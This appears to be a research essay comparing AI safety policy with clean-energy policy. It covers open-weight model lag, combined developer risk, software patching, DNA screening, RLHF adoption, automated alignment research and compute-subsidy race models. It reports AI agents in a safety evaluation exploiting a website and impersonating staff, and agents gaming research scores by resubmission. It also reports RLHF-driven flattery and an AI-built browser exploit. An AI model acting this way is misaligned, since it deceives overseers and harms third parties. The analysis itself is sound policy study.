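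The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B when Meta published it in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out. It also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

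All these figures understate how far ahead the leaders are, because they include only models on public sale. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Chinese developers have kept this close with far less hardware. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by Epoch AI's estimate. A rule that bound only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would cover the most capable models on sale, but other companies would offer models about as good as the ones the leaders had three months earlier.

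### How long each capability stays with a few firms

Using AI at a given level of ability also gets cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. They also find that the cost of AI has fallen 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

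The main example is a test of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

Both of those models belong to OpenAI, so the drop in price let many more people use this ability but gave no one outside the company a say over its safeguards. The price also covers only running a model, and a company that wants its own still has to pay to train it. Development can therefore stay concentrated even after prices collapse. A developer loses control over a particular ability when someone else publishes the weights of a model that matches it. After that, a rule for the original developer no longer determines who can use that ability.

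At late-2026 rates, this takes between two and seven months. Such a model at first needs powerful servers, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A government that regulates only the leading developers may therefore have a few months of real influence over each new ability, and perhaps a year before that ability reaches ordinary computers.

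In an experiment reported by Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch AI researchers had GLM 5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox web browser, offline and without human help. The model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. It failed to do the same to Chrome. If the cost of such attacks fell 13-fold a year, a $1,000 attack would cost $77 after one year and $6 after two. Nobody has shown that the cost of hacking follows the same trend as the cost of answering test questions, but even a much slower fall would put these attacks within reach of many people.

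How much a few months' lead matters depends on the danger. If the danger is that an AI system will outwit the people overseeing it, the main concern is the newest models, which a few companies build. A model that can break into hospital networks stays dangerous after newer models appear, for as long as the networks remain vulnerable. For that risk, the months before others catch up are mainly useful for repairing the networks.

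### How risks from several developers combine

Total emissions are the sum of what each source emits. If five power plants each emit 2 million tons of carbon dioxide and four of them cut their emissions by 90%, the total falls from 10 million tons to 2.8 million.

A catastrophe, by contrast, either happens or it doesn't. Suppose each developer has some chance *r* of causing one in the next decade, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so follows the formula for the unilateralist's curse, except that *r* can differ between developers:

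total risk = 1 − Π(1 − *r*)

The symbol Π means multiplying together every developer's chance of causing no catastrophe. If five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If four of them cut their risk to 0.2%, the total falls to 2.8%. If the fifth developer is reckless and its risk is 20%, the total starts at 26.2%, and the same cuts by the other four lower it only to 20.6%.

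Adding the risks would have given nearly the same answers: a fall from 10% to 2.8% in one case and from 28% to 20.8% in the other. AI therefore differs from emissions because one developer can account for most of the total, not because of the formula for combining risks. If the reckless developer halved its risk to 10% and the other four did nothing, the total would fall to 17.0%, a bigger improvement than the other four can achieve with a tenfold cut.

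Voluntary policies work less well when it matters who takes part. A clean-technology rebate goes to the households that are easiest to persuade, which does no harm when everyone's emissions count equally. A payment for safer AI would probably attract the developers that already care most about safety, and they may have the least risk left to remove.

Spreading a dangerous ability to more organisations can also cancel out the care each one takes. Fifty organisations that each carry a 0.2% risk produce a total risk of 9.5%, about the same as five organisations at 2% each. As open-weight models gain such an ability, the number of organisations that have it can rise well past fifty.

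These percentages are invented, and real developers' risks are not independent. If all five used the same safety method and it could only fail for all of them at once, the total risk would be closer to 2% than to 9.6%, and improving that one method would protect everyone. Competition could instead raise the total risk, since a reckless developer may hurry the others. Slowing that developer down would then help more than the formula implies, which is one reason people are interested in agreements among competitors.

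### The argument that deployment matters more

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that both benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organizations. They also argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did.

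"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organisations are slow to adopt new methods where mistakes can do serious harm, and that safety is a major reason. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistics. It also describes a tool for predicting sepsis, built by the health software company Epic, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help in predicting sepsis before a doctor notices it.

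They also note that electric power brought few gains in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the organizations that matter most for safety are the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. There are many of them, so the policies that spread solar power might suit them well. They recommend responding to catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

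Their case for slow adoption has weakened since 2024. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Customers would be unlikely to spend this much on something they rarely use. But much of the revenue may come from a few uses, such as programming, where mistakes are relatively easy to catch, and AI could still take decades to transform hospitals.

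A more basic objection is that some harms don't require wide adoption. A model that acts against its developer's wishes could do so while working on the developer's own research. A thief needs to steal the weights only once. An attacker with $1,000 and an open-weight model doesn't have to wait for factories or hospitals to reorganise, and might benefit if they adopt new defences slowly.

Small incidents during testing already suggest that AI agents can create risks without any customer using them. In October 2026, AI agents in another organization's safety evaluation tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, Epoch AI reported. The agents reached no private data, and the incident was far from a catastrophe.

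Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about failures like the sepsis tool, where the harm grows with the number of hospitals that buy it. Their argument is much less convincing for internal use and stolen weights. Resilience is worth having in either case, because an attacker who can act without anyone's cooperation still needs a vulnerable target. Many organisations have to help make targets less vulnerable, so the comparison with clean energy works better here.

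### Patching software

Many people have to act before a software flaw stops being dangerous. Someone has to find it and confirm that it is real, the people who maintain the software have to write a repair (a patch), and users have to install it. Many maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free, are volunteers.

The Firefox experiment took advantage of the last step. Developers often publish a patch before it reaches users, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. GLM 5.3 worked backwards from these patches to build its attacks. The same delay between publishing a patch and users receiving it exists in other browsers, phone operating systems and internet routers.

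With AI, finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and software companies access to its strongest models so that they can repair important software before attackers have similar tools. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an outside count of the project's public records by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck.

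| Project Glasswing's public records, November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Awaiting a report to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The fixed flaws are about 0.6% of everything found and 4% of the distinct flaws in the ledger. The gap between findings and fixes widened between September and November, when Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

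These numbers probably make the project look worse than it is. The ledger covers only open-source software, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, so it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual. Unlike most volunteers, large companies can pay engineers to deal with a sudden increase in reported flaws.

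Many of the reported flaws also turn out to be harmless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity. Every false alarm takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

Checking by hand is a bottleneck for Anthropic too. By October 2026 it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. This is effectively a generous subsidy, but it mostly makes finding flaws cheaper, and finding them is no longer the hard part. The original project had the same imbalance. It launched with $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's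 models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, as 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026).

AI may eventually write the patches as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then two leading models, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the software did. Few patches succeeded. The models often blocked some attacks but missed others, or wrote code that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. Both models have since been overtaken, so newer ones may do better.

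Several clean-energy policies would fit this problem. Grants that pay maintainers to check and fix flaws would work much like a solar rebate, since some maintainers will take on more repairs if they are paid for the time, and each repair is useful even if other projects make none. Public research could improve tools that test whether a patch works. If those tools get cheaper and better with use, early adopters will also help later ones.

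Getting users to install patches calls for a rule more like Britain's new building standard for solar panels. Requiring devices to update themselves would spare millions of people the decision. Rebates would work poorly, because few people would fill out a form to get paid for updating a router. Influence between neighbours would probably do little either, since people can't see whether their neighbours have updated their software.

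Patching most machines helps a lot against attacks that hit computers indiscriminately. If nine in ten machines have the patch, the attacker reaches only the remaining tenth. It helps less against a determined attacker targeting one particular hospital, because a single unpatched machine there may be enough.

### Screening DNA orders

Many companies sell custom-made DNA to laboratories around the world. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This makes it harder to build a biological weapon from a design, whether or not AI helped with the design. The benefit is largely an externality, because screening costs the company money and can delay orders, while most of the people it protects will never buy DNA.

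Free software or a subsidy for each screened order would persuade more companies that sell DNA to screen their orders. But a customer whom one company turns away can try another. If nine in ten companies screen, someone planning an attack can look for the tenth, so high adoption does less good than it would with solar panels. DNA sellers are numerous, like buyers of clean technology, but the few that don't screen can matter as much as a reckless AI developer.

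Subsidies are still useful for making screening cheap and routine, so that a later legal requirement would cost honest companies little. Public research funders could also pay only for DNA from companies that screen. That would give most sellers a strong reason to screen, though a seller could still skip it and serve customers who pay with their own money. Screening by sellers also misses DNA that laboratories make on their own machines. Requiring manufacturers to build screening into those machines could narrow this gap.

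## Public research into safer methods that developers could adopt

Software maintainers and DNA sellers can protect people with tools that somebody else paid to develop. Some AI safety advocates hope that frontier developers will do the same, if governments pay for research into safer ways of training models. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers outside the leading companies can find safer methods.
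2. These methods cost a developer little, or make its product better.
3. Developers therefore adopt them without a law that requires it.
4. Because there are few frontier developers, their adoption covers most of the risk.

AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. It wanted to persuade officials in Washington, who had become wary of safety measures that might slow American companies down, that safety could be a competitive advantage. Solar panels cost $100 a watt in the 1970s and cost less than $0.30 now. In 2015, the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, switched to renewable energy because wind and solar offered lower and steadier costs. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* draws a similar parallel. The first remedies people thought of were using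 far less energy to address climate change and halting work on advanced models to address AI risks. Both were very burdensome, which made innovations such as better solar panels and AI alignment attractive.

AE Studio lists ten papers in which alignment techniques improved a model's performance. Several of these techniques mainly make models better at mathematics. Developers would want that improvement anyway, and it doesn't necessarily make a model less dangerous. AE Studio considers such methods highly unlikely to be enough for AI systems much more capable than people.

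The AI researcher Abram Demski wants to develop a safer kind of AI so that developers have something to switch to. Demski argues that a company with no alternative has a strong reason to explain away signs that its models are dangerous. The alternative could be a small change to today's models, a design based on a completely new theory, or anything in between. To show that it works, Demski suggests building a system that does better on several existing demonstrations of unsafe behavior without gaming the tests.

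Research into safer methods of building AI is closer to solar power than most safety work is, because the new methods would replace the old ones. They don't have to be cheaper from the start, as long as they are good enough to use once the old methods look too dangerous.

### How training from human feedback spread

The main precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AE Studio describes as an alignment technique that virtually all the major developers now use. After its initial training, a language model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a Meta model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about plant breeders' rights.

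RLHF turns such a model into an assistant in three steps. Developers first train it on questions with good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of its answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The usual formula for those scores is:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(B's score − A's score))

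If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer it 73% of the time.

Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, recalls that most machine-learning researchers then thought human judgments were too expensive to train on. He wanted to get a simple version of such training working so that researchers could study its failures and fix them. That year, he and his colleagues used human judgments to train agents to play Atari games. Another OpenAI team finished a first version for language models in 2019.

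In January 2022, after more than a year of trials with customers, OpenAI made models trained to follow instructions the default for programmers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. Raters preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The additional training used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the initial training. But it made the models worse at some academic tests, and OpenAI warned that developers are less likely to adopt techniques with this effect. Its researchers avoided most of the loss by including some of GPT-3's original training text in the additional training.

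Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that this safety tax depends on model size. Small models got worse at many tests after RLHF, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

ChatGPT made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) famous in late 2022, but many companies still doubted they needed it. Lambert recalls that a popular claim was that training on example answers was enough. By July 2023, RLHF had become the primary way to prepare language models for release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which cites OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In Lambert's account, some form of training on preferences has been a basic requirement for releasing a good model since late 2023. That was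 about six years after the Atari experiments but less than two years after OpenAI made models trained this way its default.

In May 2023, researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. No influential model used it until the autumn, when open-weight developers discovered that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each training step. After that it spread quickly. Outside research can therefore reach developers within months, although this method made training simpler rather than safer.

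### Safety or a better product

Christiano worked on RLHF for safety reasons, but companies adopted it mainly because it improved their products. How much it improved them is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models already were.

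A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Another commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the guess about Sydney's training.

If Habryka is right, a safety method that developers adopt because it makes AI more profitable also attracts investment, which may bring dangerous models sooner. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Even a sixteen-week speedup would be reasonable if the method removed a serious danger, but it is much harder to justify for a method that mostly makes chatbots more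 pleasant.

Pleasing users can also make a model less trustworthy. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher. If people choose the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons, the formula above gives that answer a score about 0.4 points higher, and a model that always flatters will outscore one that flatters half the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of flattery get stronger after RLHF. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering to be reliable.

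OpenAI could correct that fault because people noticed it. Customers can't tell when a model is hiding what it is doing, and raters can't mark down an answer that looks fine but isn't. The adoption of RLHF is therefore good evidence that developers will adopt safety methods with benefits their customers can see, but weak evidence about whether they will adopt methods for preventing hidden or rare failures.

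### Has society ever chosen a safer but less competitive technology?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, challenged Demski's plan by asking whether humanity had ever deliberately and successfully steered toward a significantly less competitive technology because it was safer. Plastic billiard balls spared elephants, but they wouldn't count as a precedent because they replaced ivory ones mainly for being far cheaper.

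Commenters gave many examples of people moving to safer products. As chemistry advanced, people switched to explosives that didn't go off by accident, and doctors gained medicines with fewer side effects. These products were also effective, so users gave up little by switching. Other commenters listed leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), which much of the world gave up once the harm was clear. One added that governments impose safety standards on almost everything people buy, which makes products less competitive than they could be.

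Gietelink Oldenziel then narrowed the question to cases in which society had purposely developed a slightly less competitive technology, based on a different principle, to replace a harmful one. He considered solar power the best candidate, but noted that it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. He also doubted that subsidies had contributed much compared with general technical progress. Habryka replied that solar and wind had made a huge difference, and that renewables supplied around 40% of the European Union's energy. Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that this figure was for electricity, which is only part of energy use.

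He seems too skeptical about solar power. Rebates caused about half of the installations in California's program, and purchases like those helped lower the price of later panels. But none of the examples clearly shows companies accepting a worse product for long just because it was safer. Usually the safer technology became about as good, or a government paid for the change or ordered it. Research can help in both cases, since a ban is easier to pass when a decent substitute exists. It probably can't persuade a developer to voluntarily adopt a safer method that is much worse or more expensive.

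Some doubt that a fundamentally different kind of AI could compete. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects making one competitive to be very hard and prefers other approaches. One reply was that researchers know roughly what a training run of a given size costs, so testing a safer design mainly requires raising the money. Somebody might provide it if the safety case were strong enough.

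### What automated researchers can find

Ngo argues in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that alignment research is much harder to accelerate than renewable energy, partly because funding is less of a bottleneck and partly because progress is harder to measure. Alignment has no equivalent of the cost per watt that engineers use to compare solar panels.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They set AI agents to work as researchers. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and shared the results, for up to 48 hours. The agents tried to increase this fraction on three to five tests at once:

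share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 out of 100 closes a quarter of the gap to 100. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

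For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers, so a public program could use agents to try many ideas.

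Public research that used AI agents would have to check for cheating. Chen and colleagues detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

They also ran an early test on a much stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Main tests | Test on a Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
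| Model they tried to improve | Open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What they could change | Training methods and data | Training data only |
| Failures tackled | One at a time | All ten together |
| What they tried to improve | Scores on public tests | Score in a simulated audit |

In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This result is the most direct sign so far that automated safety research could be useful for a commercial model, and that a somewhat weaker AI can help align a stronger one.

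The result is less impressive than the two scores suggest. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agent was also trying to raise its score on the audit that produced the 65%, whereas in the main tests the audit was a separate check. And Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more problems than these ten.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models go through. They acknowledge that their approach works only on failures that people already know how to test for. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer. Others may be new or very rare. The catastrophic risks from frontier AI probably depend more on failures like these than on the ones that public tests cover.

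### Access and secrecy

Outside researchers usually work at a much smaller scale than developers. In the main tests, each method had about half an hour of training on one processor. Lambert writes that a single experiment in current large-scale reinforcement learning research can take 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours, or 20,000 to 200,000 times as much.

Tests on small models can give a misleading picture of how well a safety method will work on large ones. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, RLHF reduced the performance of small models more than that of larger ones. Some other safety methods don't work on small models at all. Paul Christiano had expected some techniques that build on RLHF to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger.

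Public funding can pay for more processors, and AE Studio proposes that data centers on federal land reserve part of their computing power for alignment research. But funding can't buy access to a model that a company won't share. Chen and Kirchner could experiment on an unfinished Claude model because they worked at Anthropic, Chen through its fellowship program. Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF inside OpenAI, which makes it a poor example of outside research. The best open-weight models are a partial substitute, since they were about three months behind the leading closed models in late 2026, but a developer would still have to check that a method tested on them works on its own model.

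Outsiders also don't know what developers already do. Lambert describes open research groups as struggling to reproduce, or even know about, basic techniques that the leading companies use. These groups may spend years solving a problem that a company has already solved, or design a method that doesn't fit how companies now train models. Secrecy between companies is also a problem, because a safety method that one company keeps to itself doesn't protect users of the others' models.

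Developers have the most reason to hide the methods that improve their products, and rivals would most readily adopt those same methods. Public research helps because governments can require the researchers they fund to publish. But developers have sometimes published such methods without public funding. OpenAI and Anthropic both published research on RLHF that their competitors later used.

Sharing results may speed up the research itself. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results on flattery, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

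### What changes with few adopters

Researchers need to invent a training method only once. Copying the 2,400 examples from the Claude test would cost almost nothing, and using them requires no factories or installers, so a government that funds such work doesn't have to build a mass market. A method that fits the way companies already train their models could reach every frontier developer within months.

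However, an immature method is less likely to find adopters in a small market. An early electric car with a short range still suits somebody with a short commute, and such buyers help to pay for the development of better cars. A training method that reduces a model's performance by a tenth may not suit any frontier developer, and then none of them would gain the experience that might reduce the loss. Public research therefore has to make a method nearly competitive before anyone adopts it.

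A single refusal also matters much more among AI developers than among households. If each of five developers had an independent 90% chance of adopting a method, the chance that all five would adopt it is only 59% (0.9⁵), and a developer that refused might be the most reckless. But developers' decisions affect each other. A developer that rejects a method like RLHF falls behind, so competition helps the method spread. If a method is costly, a developer that refuses it gets ahead, which gives the others a reason to drop it too.

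Even if every developer adopted a safer method, much of the risk might remain. Nearly every major developer has used RLHF for about three years, and Christiano never expected the basic version to be enough for much more capable systems. Commenters on AE Studio's essay objected that the approach assumes someone will solve the problem of deceptive models before superintelligent ones arrive. The reply was that there might be enough time, but nobody could be sure.

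A commenter on Demski's plan argued that unfinished research is still worth funding because AI systems could complete it later, guided by human ideas. Chen and colleagues, however, found that AI agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But all of those runs had clear tests to optimize, and human ideas may be worth more on problems where nobody yet knows what to measure.

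## Subsidies and prizes when only a few firms can receive them

When a California household took a solar rebate, its neighbour's reasons for buying or not buying panels hardly changed. The neighbour still had the same roof and electricity bill, and could claim the same rebate. If anything, the neighbour became slightly more likely to buy, since each installation made solar a little cheaper and more familiar. A government could also pay AI developers to adopt safer methods, but developers compete with each other. If the subsidy gives one of them cheaper computing power, its rivals become more likely to lose and may respond by cutting back on safety.

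### A contest between developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled this competition mathematically in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning a contest, such as the race to build a very valuable AI system. More safety lowers the chance that it causes a disaster, which would hurt every developer.

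The compute a developer spends on performance, Xp, gives it a performance level p:

p = B·Xp^β

B is how productive the developer is, and β is how fast performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. The compute it spends on safety, Xs, gives it a safety level s:

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of no disaster. A and α play the same roles for safety as B and β do for performance. The last term reflects the possibility that more capable systems are harder to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer does more safety work. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax. A negative θ would mean better systems are easier to make safe, which might be true of self-driving cars.

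A developer's chance of winning is its p divided by the sum of everyone's p. The winner gets its reward only if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, all the developers suffer a loss. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

Suppose two identical developers each put 50 units of compute into performance and 50 into safety, and each is 90% safe. Let α and β be 0.5 and θ be 1. A government gives one of them another 50 units, which it spends on performance. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59%, and its rival's falls to 41%. The rival can get back to 46% by moving 25 units from safety to performance, but that leaves it only 84% safe. The subsidized developer also becomes less safe, at 86%, because its system is more capable and it has done no more safety work. If the rival does move those 25 units, the chance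 that neither developer causes a disaster falls from 81% to 72%.

Whether the rival would do this depends on how much it fears a disaster. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the Nash equilibrium, in which each developer makes its best choice given what the others choose.

### What compute subsidies do in the model

Cheaper compute for every developer can make AI safer or more dangerous. If a developer multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by *c*, its safety odds change by a factor of:

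c^(α − θβ)

When α and β are both 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds of safety by 0.84 if θ is 1.5 and by 1.19 if θ is 0.5. A developer that starts out 90% safe would end up about 88% safe in the first case and 91% safe in the second. Both changes would be larger if compute grew tenfold.

This calculation assumes that the developer keeps the same balance between safety and performance. When Jensen and colleagues let identical developers choose their own balance, cheaper compute again made a disaster less likely only if θ was below α/β, which is 1 in this example. Nobody knows what θ is for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 research on training from human feedback, in which helpful and harmless models improved similarly with size. That is mild evidence for a low θ, but it concerns a chatbot's answers rather than the control of very capable systems.

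A government that can charge developers different prices can also make a disaster as unlikely as it likes by giving one developer a large enough subsidy. The other developers fall so far behind that the favored one no longer has to hurry and can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely unless θ is low. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, explains that a small lead can be especially bad because the developers behind may give up safety to catch up.

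The very large subsidy is hard to recommend because the government would be paying to create something close to a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The result also depends on winning being the developer's only reason to improve performance. A company that wants more capable AI for its own sake might use the cheap compute to build it.

With a moderate subsidy, the government has to decide whom to help. Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halved the price of compute for one or both. When θ was moderately high, subsidizing the more productive developer was best because it reduced the competitive pressure on the leader. When θ was higher still, subsidizing neither was best. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidizing the less productive one was better. Both were willing to invest in safety at that level of θ,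 but a wider gap would have pushed the weaker one to cut corners.

In the model, a government can reliably reduce risk by subsidizing the developer that cares most about safety only if its rival believes safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. With smaller differences in belief, subsidizing the more careful developer often makes a disaster more likely. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. A reckless developer that falls behind cuts a lot of safety, more than a careful one would.

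Paying companies for being reckless would be a strange policy, mainly because companies could pretend to be reckless in order to qualify. The model leaves out this possibility because its developers choose only once.

Jensen and colleagues also assume that compute is the only input, that each developer knows everything about the others, and that the number of developers is fixed. A generous subsidy could drive some developers out of the race or attract new ones that want the money, and foreign developers a few months behind would keep going either way. The four results held for many combinations of values, but they have not been proven mathematically.

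An experiment somewhat supports the idea that people take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately, but each one also raised their own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

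Players chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected a higher maximum to make them more careful. In a later search for other patterns, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but that pattern was statistically weaker. The experiment studied people playing a short game, not AI companies, and should be repeated to test these patterns directly. If they hold, making risk-taking more expensive for one developer may do little while its rivals are speeding up.

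### Attaching conditions to the money

In his summary of the first paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, his summary of later work with the same co-authors, compares three alternatives with a general compute subsidy.

| Policy | What happens to a developer | Main weakness |
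|---|---|---|
| General compute subsidy | It pays less for compute, whatever the use | It may spend the savings on performance |
| Safety-only subsidy | It pays less for safety research | It can move its own money to performance |
| Certified subsidy | It pays less for everything if an auditor finds its plans safe enough | It can refuse the money and the conditions |
| Penalty | It pays a charge if an auditor finds its plans not safe enough | Someone needs the power to collect the charge |

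All three alternatives did better than the general subsidy. The certified subsidy and the penalty could produce much more safety than the safety-only subsidy and cost much less.

A subsidy for safety alone can end up funding performance when a company has a fixed budget. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on performance and $200 million on safety, and the government pays half of the safety bill. If the developer keeps its safety program the same size and spends the $100 million it saves on performance, its performance budget grows by 12.5%. With β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, it goes from 90% safe to about 89% safe, so the subsidy does slight harm. In practice, the developer would also do more safety work, because each dollar it spends on safety now buys twice as much. The net effect is probably good, but smaller than the size of the subsidy suggests.

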